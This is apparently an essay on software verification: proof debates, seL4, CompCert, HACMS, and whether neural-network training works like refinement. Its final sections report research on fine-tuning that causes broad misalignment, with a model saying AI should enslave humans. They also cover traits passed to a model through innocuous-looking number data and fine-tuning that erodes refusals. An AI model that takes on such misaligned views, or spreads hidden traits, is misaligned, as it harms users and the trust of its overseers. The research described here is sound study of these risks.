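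A specification is also a poor check on a program if the same people keep adjusting each to fit the other. Suppose a programmer can't prove that the division program with the faulty guard r > b is correct, and so changes the postcondition from r < b to r ≤ b. The proof now succeeds, but the program still returns a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 6 when it divides 12 by 6.

De Millo and colleagues were less convincing about changes to software, where they saw no reason to believe that a proof could carry over even to a program that differed by one line. If a team replaces the simple division program with Dijkstra's faster one, it has to prove only the new program. The proofs of all the code that calls it remain valid because they rely only on the specification of division. This does not help if the specification changes, and the critics thought that the specifications of real systems change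 daily or even hourly.

In *A Polemical Overreach*, Lipton (2019) reports that a book of 46 classic computer science papers was going to include the one he wrote with De Millo and Perlis, and that a colleague of the book's editor had accused the paper of "polemical overreach". The accusation fits its prediction about the verifier, but not its warning about specifications.

### The program and the machine

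The philosopher James Fetzer's objection would apply even if people read every line of a proof. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that the term "program verification" confuses algorithms with programs running on computers. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, but only empirical evidence can support claims about the physical effects of running a program.

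For example, suppose a computer divides 17 by 5 and correctly gets q = 3 and r = 2. It stores the 2 as 00000010. If a stray particle flips the third digit from the right, r becomes 00000110, which is 6. The computer then returns 3 with a remainder of 6, although every step of the proof is still valid.

Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable, general method for guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility". A group of researchers replied in a joint letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that he had misrepresented their goals, because program verification does not aim at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, recalls that Fetzer also wanted the US government to stop funding the field. To refute Fetzer, Ladkin argues that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that every program provably meets a specification that requires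 nothing, so verification is possible. The argument is valid, but it does not answer Fetzer's main point, because a specification that requires nothing places no demands on the machine.

A better answer is to state the assumption about the machine explicitly. The proof then shows that the program meets its specification if the machine behaves as a certain model describes, and experiments can test whether it does. Appel and colleagues, for instance, included a description of the Sparc processor in their trusted base. Engineers can run instructions on real chips and compare the results with such a description. If the results match, the tests support every proof that relies on that description.

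Other engineers work in much the same way. They calculate whether a bridge will bear a load, and they test the steel. De Millo and colleagues themselves write that we trust the equations for stress because we see bridges that stand.

Suppose tests show that a chip corrupts at most one division in a trillion. If a proved division program runs on this chip and the proof's other assumptions hold, the program's answers are wrong no more often than that. The program with the faulty guard r > b would give wrong answers even on a perfect chip. Fetzer is right that the limit rests on evidence, and the limit may be wrong if the chip overheats or someone tampers with it. But with the proof, engineers need evidence only about the chip, and they can reuse that evidence for the next program.

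### Reliability without proof

Hoare, who had given supporters of proof their rules, also presented the evidence most awkward for them. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) recalled that twenty years earlier it had seemed reasonable to expect errors to severely limit the size of software, since delivered programs contained roughly one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited an analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten, mostly through wrong radiation doses for cancer patients.

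Hardly any of this software had a proof. Hoare credited methods that other engineers also use:

- Designers had to convince a group of colleagues at each stage before a project could continue.
- Good teams treated a failed test as a sign that something was wrong with how they worked, and looked for the cause.
- Programmers added generous safety margins. In one kind of system, programs that regularly checked the main data tables and reset suspicious entries raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

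Hoare found it harder to explain why ordinary debugging works. Correcting errors one at a time seems like fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite. He suggested that there might be two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Similarly, most people use a program in much the same few ways, so they soon meet the common errors, which programmers remove, while the rare ones remain. Suppose users discover 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would not recur for 5,000 years. The program then contains about 500,000 such errors. Correcting every one that turns up would take a thousand years to remove a fifth of them, so Hoare thought it better to leave them alone.

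Hoare still considered theory useful. Research on proofs had shaped programming languages, for example through type checking, in which a compiler confirms that each variable holds only values of its declared type. This check is a small proof about every program the compiler accepts. He also wanted full proofs for the most critical parts of large systems, such as the code that coordinates parallel processes, where an error can escape tests for years and then cost millions.

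Errors that users rarely trigger are harmless only as long as nobody looks for them. Random tests will most likely miss the error in the faulty division program, but an attacker who reads the code can trigger it on the first attempt by setting a equal to b, and can repeat it at will. An error that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years can therefore be as useful to an attacker as one they meet every day.

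Searching for such errors used to take a lot of skilled work, but AI has made it much easier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave nine of its models the source code of programs with 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models had probably read about many of the older bugs in training. But Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them without the code, while Sonnet 4.5 found none of the nine. The tests also turned up 316 other bugs in old versions of the programs, including 127 that were neither fixed nor known to the maintainers.

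Defenders can use the same models, so this alone is not an argument for proofs. But fixing what the models find still means removing bugs one at a time, and nobody knows how many they miss. In another part of the experiment, Claude Mythos 5 looked for bugs by attempting informal proofs of correctness. It found eight of the 21 bugs from the code alone, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule the code was supposed to follow. The rule was a strong hint, but the result fits Hoare's remark that finding a bug in a line of reasoning is much easier than finding one in a line of code, provided that someone has stated the right rule.

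### Testing software after its verification

Will Wilson, a present-day sceptic with experience of both methods, heads Antithesis, which sells a testing service. In a press release, Antithesis (2026) claims that its simulations inject common faults and test years of real-world operation in a few hours. According to Inc. Russia, Wilson points out that a mathematical proof does not protect software against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found further faults in the verified code through its own tests.

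Wilson has a commercial interest in persuading people that they need more tests, although his company has also paid for the method he criticises. Inc. Russia does not specify what the proofs covered, which affects what his experience shows. If someone has proved the division program correct and a test shows it dividing 12 by 6 wrongly, something in the trusted base is broken. But if the program crashes because a user enters 0 as the divisor, the proof still holds, because its precondition excludes that input. The customer has a broken program in both cases and is right to want tests, but only the first case casts doubt on the proof.

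Wilson's own company, Antithesis, does not treat testing and formal verification as rivals. In the company's *Why Antithesis?* (2026), Hillel Wayne, who works there, describes them as different trade-offs and rejects the idea that formal verification is simply a more advanced form of testing. In its *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), he and Rohan Padhye build formal models of two widely used libraries for Raft, a method of keeping copies of data on several computers consistent. They then use tests to check whether the models correspond to the software, which is a practical form of Fetzer's problem.

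### What a proof removes

A program can fail its users because its specification is wrong, because an assumption about its surroundings is false, or because the code doesn't meet the specification. With a machine-checked proof, the last of these can happen only if the checker, or something else in the trusted base, is faulty. The chance of a failure is therefore at most

P(wrong specification) + P(false assumption) + P(code violates specification)

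without a proof, and at most

P(wrong specification) + P(false assumption) + P(faulty checker)

with one. The sceptics have shown that the first two terms can be large and that a proof does not remove them. But they are there without a proof too. It would follow that a proof adds nothing only if the code were already almost certain to meet its specification, or if having a proof made one of the other terms larger.

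De Millo and colleagues feared the second possibility. They called it the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail leave out its safeguards, so the damage is enormous when it does fail. The designers of the programming language Euclid, for example, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, similarly warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security.

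Developers can avoid the Titanic effect by keeping the safeguards. A proved division program can still check the quotient q and remainder r before it returns them. If a stray particle changes the remainder from 2 to 6, the check computes 3·5 + 6 = 21 instead of 17, so the program can divide again.

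## Costs and defects in verified software

Supporters of correct-by-construction development believe it saves work on proofs, while supporters of after-the-fact verification like that it lets programmers write code as they always have. Finding out which approach gives better software for the effort requires building the same programs both ways, which one group of researchers did on a very small scale. Most of the other evidence comes from large projects that were built only once.

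### Ten students and two small programs

In *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2020) gave ten students at TU Braunschweig in Germany two tasks, finding the position of the largest element in an array and dividing a by b without using the language's own division. Six students used CorC, which checks derivations, for the array task and KeY, which checks finished programs, for the division. The other four did the reverse. Both tools use KeY's prover, so they could prove much the same things.

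The researchers supplied the preconditions and postconditions. The students had 30 minutes per task to write the code, which took under ten lines, and the conditions inside it, such as loop invariants. The researchers saved a snapshot each time a student ran the verifier, for a total of 347.

| Result after 30 minutes | KeY | CorC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 8 | 4 |
| Code with defects | 2 | 4 |
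| Incomplete code | 0 | 2 |
| Correct invariants and intermediate conditions | 2 | 3 |
| Verified programs | 2 | 3 |

With KeY, six of the ten programs were already correct when the students first ran the verifier, but it accepted none of them because the invariants were wrong or too weak. The students often changed the code instead of the invariants. One correct program went through up to ten other correct versions. A student working on the array kept reversing the loop's direction, when the invariant only needed to record which elements the loop had already examined.

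With CorC, only one student started with correct code. The students later fixed 12 of the 15 defects the researchers could count with CorC and 3 of 4 with KeY, so the rates were similar. Most students thought CorC was better for avoiding or fixing defects, because it links each failed proof to one statement. But when asked which tool they would use for verification, five chose CorC and four chose KeY, whose Java syntax they already knew.

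These results are weak evidence for either approach. The tools differed by only one verified program. The difference in correct programs, eight with KeY and four with CorC, would arise by chance about one time in six if the tools made no difference. Three of the four correct CorC programs had a proof, compared with two of the eight correct KeY programs. Supporters of construction would expect this, but the students who finished in CorC's unfamiliar editor may have been the better programmers. The study also left out writing the specification, which can be much of the work in a real project. The later experiment with CorC's block rules doesn't help compare construction with after-the-fact verification, since its five participants only compared two forms of construction.

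### Praxis and the Paris metro

The best-known commercial figures for correct-by-construction development come from Praxis, a British company that built safety-critical and security-critical software. Anthony Hall, who developed its method with colleagues there, reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, at up to around 30 lines per programmer per day, on his web page *Correctness by Construction*. *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* (Hall, 2007) gives a defect rate of 0.75 per thousand lines for a 1992 project and below 0.1 for the later ones. Hall also writes that the method costs no more than conventional development and that Praxis routinely offers a warranty.

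All of this is self-reported. Hall compares one Praxis project, which had 0.04 defects per thousand lines, with averages for other organisations. Those averages range from 7.5 defects per thousand lines for the least disciplined processes to 1.05 for the most disciplined. One good project will usually beat an average, but a factor of 26 is hard to explain by selection alone. The warranty is also some evidence, since Praxis would have lost money if its software had often failed.

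Praxis called its method "Correctness by Construction". Its engineers wrote a formal specification, checked it, designed the system and coded it in SPARK, using proofs where they seemed worth the cost. They did not derive programs in Dijkstra's sense. They also recorded when they introduced and removed each error. In one project, they found 57 specification errors while still working on the system's architecture. One specification error survived until customers were using the system.

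Hall is sceptical about both refinement and proof. He writes that the theory of refinement requires a program to match its specification perfectly, though specifications are always somewhat idealised. The theory also assumes that the program has the same operations as the specification, while in practice several machines running bought-in software may carry out a single operation. He calls proving programs correct an impossible goal that would make a negligible difference to quality. So Praxis's record supports precise specifications and early checks, but not deriving code by proved steps.

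The B method is closer to what Dijkstra had in mind. Matra Transport used it for the safety-critical software of the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998. The company reported that its engineers refined their specifications into about 86,000 lines of Ada, proved some 27,800 obligations, and found no bugs in this software in later tests. These figures also come from the manufacturer, and they don't show how the same engineers would have done with another method.

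### How seL4 was built

The seL4 microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which has unlimited access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they built and verified it in Australia:

1. They wrote an abstract specification of what each system call does. This took about four person-months.
2. They designed the kernel as a prototype in Haskell, a language that is easier to reason about than C, and ran it on simulated hardware. Another program translated the prototype into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The prototype took about two person-years.
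3. They rewrote the prototype in C by hand to make it fast, which took two person-months.
4. They proved that the translated prototype refines the abstract specification, which took eight person-years.
5. They proved that the C code refines the translated prototype, which took almost three person-years.

Since refinement is transitive, the C code refines the abstract specification. Correct-by-construction development uses the same reasoning, but here the programmers wrote the C code before anyone had proved it correct, as in after-the-fact verification. They also designed the kernel to be easy to verify. For example, it runs with interrupts mostly off, because code that can be interrupted anywhere is much harder to reason about.

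The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for it, says that the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the code that starts the kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20, including nine for reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would take eight person-years with its proof, twice what a standard cost model gives for an ordinary kernel of this size.

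Student projects and work on a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144, or about one for every 50 lines it covered. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or missed updates. None was a mistake in an algorithm, because the researchers had corrected those during the first refinement proof. In that earlier proof, 80% of the work went into invariants.

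They also recorded how much work it took to change the kernel, which bears on De Millo and colleagues' fear that every change would ruin a proof. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Interrupts and separate address spaces took several months to design and write, and another one and a half to two person-years to verify. Most old invariants still held after small adjustments, but the new features needed many new ones, which the whole kernel had to preserve.

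### CompCert and the price of a proof

CompCert compiles a large subset of C into machine instructions. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Xavier Leroy reports that the compiler and its proof took about three person-years and came to 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. The proof made up 76% of those lines and the compiler itself 14%. The compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from the GNU compiler at its second level of optimisation.

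CompCert translates each program in 14 passes, each with a separate proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. Leroy wrote the passes in Coq's language, so he could reason about them directly, and Coq then converted them into an executable program.

For one step, he chose to check the results instead of proving the code. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, and two values cannot share one if the program needs both at the same time. The compiler builds a graph with an edge between any two such values. An unproved routine then gives each value a colour, which stands for a register or memory slot, and a small proved checker checks that the values joined by each edge have different colours. If the check fails, the compiler stops.

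CompCert therefore combines a small checker with the other two approaches, and even its developers describe it differently. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on it, told ETAPS, a group of software conferences, that the team chose deductive verification, in which "you first write a specification, and then prove that your software satisfies" it. But *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) presents CompCert as an example of developing code and proof together.

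Fisher and colleagues also collected figures for other verified systems, including certiKOS, which lets several operating systems share a computer, and RockSalt, which checks whether machine code is safe to run in a web browser.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | about 22 |
| CompCert in 2009 | about 5,900 | about 32,000 | 3 |
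| certiKOS | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 |

The ratios are only rough, because a line of proof in one system may establish far more than a line in another. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. One sentence can specify that a compiler should preserve a program's behaviour, but a microkernel needs a long specification. A compiler also splits into passes that people can verify separately, while the parts of a microkernel depend on each other.

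Both systems have grown since 2009. By 2018, CompCert had about 100,000 lines and had taken six person-years, according to the Hasp Project. The seL4 team later proved that the kernel enforces its access rules and that its binary code behaves as its C code specifies, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The proof had reached 480,000 lines by then, according to Fisher and colleagues.

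From this experience they draw the lesson "Don't verify existing code artefacts", for much the same reasons as Dijkstra gives in the buffer example. But this is the judgement of experienced people rather than a measurement, because their list has no existing microkernel of similar size to compare with seL4.

### Attacking the vehicles

HACMS was a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to protect vehicles from hackers. It began by giving a team of professional attackers six weeks with unmodified vehicles and their documentation and source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in all of the vehicles. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, crash its operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

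Engineers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, writing much of the new code in Ivory, a restricted language whose compiler produces C without memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter would ignore malformed messages and messages from unauthorised senders. The attackers had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in.

In the second phase, the engineers used seL4 to split the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one running the critical code and the other running Linux with an unverified camera program. They set up an unmanned Boeing helicopter in a similar way. This time the attackers started with full control of the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but could not break out of the partition or disturb the flight.

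DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks. Six weeks without a break-in is a test result with the usual limits of testing, although attackers who have read the code are a much harder test than random inputs. It is hard to tell how much the proofs contributed, because the engineers had also added authentication and redesigned the software. To measure that, DARPA would have needed another quadcopter with the same redesign and no proofs. The second phase comes closest to testing a proof, because the attackers were trying to cross the boundary that seL4 has been proved to enforce.

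### Where the remaining faults were

John Regehr and his colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers. Fisher and colleagues report that by 2011 it had exposed 325 bugs in various compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in the part that first reads the C code, which had no proof then, and in the description of the hardware. Leroy had listed both among the things users still had to trust. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found none of the errors in CompCert's proved middle part that it had found in every other compiler.

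Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with lost and duplicated messages, and compared the systems with each other. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, or in what that code relied on. Verdi, for instance, assumed that a single read from the network returns a client's whole request. If only half of it had arrived, the server crashed.
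- Two were in specifications. IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program.
- Three were in the verification tools. One script read the verifier's success message and stopped before the line saying that the prover had crashed, so it could approve any program, even one that asserted something false.

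Researchers looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols of three systems and found none. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and mature systems without proofs have many known bugs in theirs. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three and none of the eleven bugs found where proved code connects to unproved code.

The study covers only three systems, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed bugs. IronFleet's developers also disputed one of the 16 bugs, because they did not think their specification should rule out repeated requests. Still, the results agree with those for CompCert. The proofs appear to have removed nearly all the faults from the code they covered, and the remaining faults were in the specifications, the tools and the surrounding code. The code and scripts at these boundaries came to only a few hundred lines, so Fonseca and colleagues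 wrote tests for them that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Combining the approaches

Construction and after-the-fact verification leave the same boundaries unproved, so these results don't favour either. The choice between them depends mostly on cost, and several researchers have tried to combine their advantages. *Correctness-by-Construction and Post-hoc Verification* (ter Beek, Hähnle and Schaefer, 2016) collects some of these attempts. In one, Watson and colleagues propose a "marriage" in which the programmer derives a program in small steps but argues for each step only informally. A verifier then checks the finished program. It can reuse the loop invariants from the derivation, which most of the students using KeY failed to find, and it catches mistakes in the informal arguments.

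Another proposal in the collection joins Event-B to Spec#, a verifier for programs in the language C#. A developer refines an abstract model in Event-B, and a tool translates the result into an algorithm that can become ordinary code. *IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, describes a method that also combines refinement with Hoare's logic. Developers use refinement for the protocol the computers follow together, and verify the program on each computer with preconditions and postconditions.

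Runge and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with more participants to measure whether any of this saves work. If the true rates of verified programs match their results, 20% with KeY and 30% with CorC, researchers would need about 290 attempts with each tool for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 23 attempts with each would give the same chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in correct code, 80% against 40%.

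A study with more students would still cover only short programs. A decisive experiment would give experienced teams, equally well trained in their tools, the same informal description of a program with a few thousand lines. Researchers would randomly assign each team to derive the program, write it first and verify it afterwards, combine the two methods, or spend the same number of hours on testing alone. Halfway through, every team would receive the same change to the requirements. The researchers would record the hours each team needed, and attackers who didn't know which method a team had used would then look for faults. With three teams for each method and a program like seL4, at an estimated eight person-years per team, the experiment would take 96 person-years, so researchers would have to choose a much smaller program or wait until proofs take less work.

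## Does neural-network training have steps like refinement?

Engineers could prove things about CompCert and seL4 because people had written the code with a proof in mind. A neural network gets its behaviour from a training run instead. A training run does resemble a derivation in one respect, since both reach the finished product through many small steps that follow fixed rules. If each gradient step counted as a refinement, developers could build a network that is correct by construction. But refinement needs four things that ordinary training lacks:

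| Refinement needs | Training has |
|---|---|
| A specification that covers all permitted inputs | Examples |
| An order in which each step keeps every earlier promise | An average loss that tends to fall |
| Parts that people can refine separately | Weights that all behaviours share |
| A proof obligation for each step | Updates that prove nothing |

Some special training methods do secure a chosen property, but developers do not train large language models this way.

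### Examples instead of a specification

The specification of division fixes q and r for every a ≥ 0 and b > 0. If a developer instead trains a network on 1,000 worked divisions of 8-bit numbers, the examples fix the answers for those 1,000 pairs and leave the other 64,280 open. A network that has learned to divide fits the examples perfectly, but so does one that returns 0 for every other pair. Trained networks are useful because they often give sensible answers to new inputs, but the examples alone don't require those answers.

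### A step that breaks a promise

A very small network shows what a gradient step preserves. It has one weight w and computes f(x) = w·x, and w starts at 1. There are two training examples: the input 1 should give 1, and the input 2 should give 4. The developer also requires f(1) to stay within 0.1 of 1, which is true at the start. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The outputs are 1 and 2, so the errors are 0 and −2. The loss, here the mean squared error, is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.
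2. The gradient of this loss is 5w − 9, which is −4 when w = 1.
3. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient raises w to 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4.
4. The outputs are now 1.4 and 2.8, and the loss is (0.16 + 1.44)/2 = 0.8.

The loss has fallen by 60%, so this was a good step by the standard that training uses. But it is not a refinement, because the previous version was certain to return 1 for the input 1, and f(1) is now 1.4, which breaks the requirement. More steps make the error at that input worse, because the loss is lowest at w = 1.8.

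This network is too small to fit both examples. A larger one, f(x) = w·x + c, fits them exactly with w = 3 and c = −2. If it starts with w = 1 and c = 0, its outputs for the two examples are the same as before, and its first step moves f(1) to 1.6. After four steps f(1) is about 1.83, and it takes about 150 steps to come back within 0.1 of 1. The loss falls at each of these steps. A developer who stops after 100 steps has cut the loss from 2 to 0.03, but f(1) is still about 1.21.

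The larger network meets the requirement in the end because the requirement happens to agree with one of the examples. If the developer had instead required f(0) to stay within 0.1 of 0, the network would meet the requirement at the start but not once it fit both examples perfectly, because it would then return −2 for the input 0.

### Shared weights and missing obligations

Refinement is monotonic, so people can refine the parts of a program separately. In the small network, however, both outputs depend on w, so raising f(2) also raises f(1). In a large network, a single training step can change all of the billions of weights, and each weight may affect many behaviours. Nobody can refine one of its layers separately, because nobody has a separate specification for that layer.

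Each refinement step also produces a proof obligation, a condition the developer must prove. In *A Framework for Automated and Certified Refinement Steps*, Griesmayer, Liu and colleagues (2011) use a tool that generates these obligations automatically. A gradient step produces only new weights. In the small example, the missing obligation is easy to write down: if w is between 0.9 and 1.1 before the step, it must still be in that range afterwards. A developer who had to prove this would have discovered the problem before moving w to 1.4. For a requirement such as "never help anyone build a bomb", nobody knows how to write the corresponding condition on the weights.

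Developers can use refinement once training is over, because the network is then a fixed formula. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) describes how a compiler turns a matrix multiplication into loops over small blocks, then into operations on several numbers at once, and finally into machine instructions. Each stage can refine the one before, so the final code does the multiplication that the first stage specified. This works because the multiplication is completely specified and separate from the rest of the program. It guarantees that the machine computes the network's formula, but the formula may still give bad answers.

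### What later training does to earlier behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve problems. Further training that adapts a model to a narrower task is called fine-tuning. If these stages were refinements, each would keep what the earlier ones had achieved.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate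 was about 50%. The broad effect did not appear when the researchers used the same code but added that the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for a class. So no one could have predicted the effect from the code alone.

Shared internal features may explain this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data affect the same few directions in a model's internal activity. These directions exist before fine-tuning, and the first gradient step already acts on them. When the researchers removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero.

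*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning made models less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the training data were ordinary maths problems.

Other researchers have found the damage smaller or less stable. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length.

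In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared models before and after further training, using 12 benchmarks and nearly 30 combinations of model and training method. They counted the questions that a model had answered correctly before and got wrong afterwards, because an average can hide such losses. For example, a model that scores 80 out of 100 both times may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. After correcting for lucky guesses, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in knowledge and culture, and often large gains in maths. Some losses were failures to follow the expected format. For instance, a model trained further on code might answer a question about a US president and then add some code.

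The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and training rewards the good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that this preserves earlier abilities much better than training on fixed examples, because it tends to find solutions close to the original model. Behaviour that seems lost may also still be present in the model. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with artificial grammars in which fine-tuning quickly suppressed a behaviour, but the internal features behind it faded only after much longer training.

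These studies disagree about how much training disrupts a model's existing behaviour, but none of them found a method that guarantees to preserve all of it. Mild forgetting is worthwhile if the model gains more than it loses. But a developer who relies on a particular behaviour has to test it again after every update, whereas a refinement step would preserve it automatically.

### The loss as a specification

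A defender of training could reply that the comparison uses the wrong specification. Suppose the specification is that the average loss on the examples is at most some number. A network with a lower loss then meets every specification of this kind that its predecessor met, and this order is transitive. A step can even be proved to preserve these specifications, because a small enough step against the full gradient cannot raise a smooth loss.

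Boiten, a specialist in refinement, goes further in *Big Data Refinement* (2016). He starts from a specification that allows either answer to a yes-or-no question. A learning program that answers "yes" with 93% confidence refines this specification, and the 93% belongs to the refinement step itself. He concludes that, with such probabilistic extensions, "refinement can be seen to subsume machine learning".

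Boiten's definition is consistent, but his first specification doesn't require the answer to be right, so a program that always answers "yes" also refines it. All the useful information is in the figure of 93%, which has to come from statistics. Boiten also treats all of learning as a single refinement, so his definition doesn't help check the gradient steps inside it.

The loss does give a real order, but that order preserves only guarantees about the average squared error. A low enough average also limits the error on each example, because with n examples no squared error can exceed n times the average. In the two-input example, a loss of at most 0.005 therefore guarantees that f(1) is within 0.1 of 1. With a million examples, the same guarantee would require a loss of at most 0.00000001. Ordinary training doesn't always preserve even guarantees about the average, because each step uses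 only a small batch of examples. In the one-weight network with w at 1.8, a step on the first example alone moves w to 1.64 and raises the average loss from 0.40 to 0.46.

A specification should also let people see what they are asking for, but training data can fail to do this. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, even though anyone reading them as a specification would have seen only harmless numbers.

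### A guarantee before training starts

Learning theory offers a better argument for the defender, because it gives a guarantee about new inputs before training starts. Suppose that training can produce any of |H| different networks, and that the developer draws m examples independently from the same distribution as the inputs the network will meet later. Call a network bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of these inputs. The guarantee then takes three steps:

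1. A bad network gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, as in Butler and Finelli's calculation for tests. This is no more than e^(−εm).
2. The chance that at least one bad network gets all the examples right is at most |H| times as large, or |H|·e^(−εm).
3. This chance is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

With that many examples, every network with no training error will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs, regardless of how training found it.

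A network with a single 16-bit weight has 65,536 possibilities, so ln|H| is about 11.1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 examples are enough. With a billion such weights, |H| is 2 to the power of 16 billion, and ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. The developer needs about 1.1 × 10¹² independent examples, and δ makes almost no difference.

Language models do learn from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But tokens in the same document are not independent, and no language model predicts all of its training text correctly. If a network may make mistakes on the examples, the standard bound on the difference between its error rates on new and old inputs is

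√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

To keep this difference below 0.01 with a billion weights, the developer needs about 5.5 × 10¹³ examples, 50 times as many as before.

A developer who instead tests the network after training needs only about 300 fresh examples without a mistake to reach the same ε and δ, however large the network is. The guarantee in advance needs many more examples because it covers every network that training might produce. It resembles correctness by construction in that nobody has to examine the result. But it is no stronger than the test's guarantee, since both limit only how often the network is wrong on average, for inputs from the same distribution. Even the faulty division program with the guard r > b easily satisfies this kind of guarantee for random 27-bit numbers.

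### Tighter bounds for language models

These numbers are so large partly because the calculation treats all possible networks as equally likely. If a short computer file can describe the trained network, the length of that file in bits can replace the 16 billion bits of the weights. The bound is tightest for a network that fits its training data well and compresses well.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presents the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for language-model pretraining, meaning bounds that are better than random guessing. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), reports that those bounds applied only to heavily compressed models, which wrote ungrammatical text. By counting tokens instead of documents as data points, Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds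 for versions of Meta's LLaMA2 with up to 70 billion weights. But these bounds cover only newly drawn next tokens for passages that occurred in the training data, not new passages.

The bounds are still loose. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The training loss is about 2, which means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The bound allows a loss of up to 3.8 on newly drawn tokens, which corresponds to about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with 50,000 for random guessing. The paper also shows that the bounds should get tighter as models grow. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a different method and gives a bound of 13.6 bits per token for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with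 a measured loss of 6.4 and 18.0 for random guessing.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give bounds much closer to measured performance. They started from a model with four billion weights and bounded its accuracy after further training on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a "teacher" model in the usual way, then transferred what it had learned to a "student" that differed from the original model by only a few adjustable numbers. Because the original model was fixed in advance, only this small difference counted towards the bound. The guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's.

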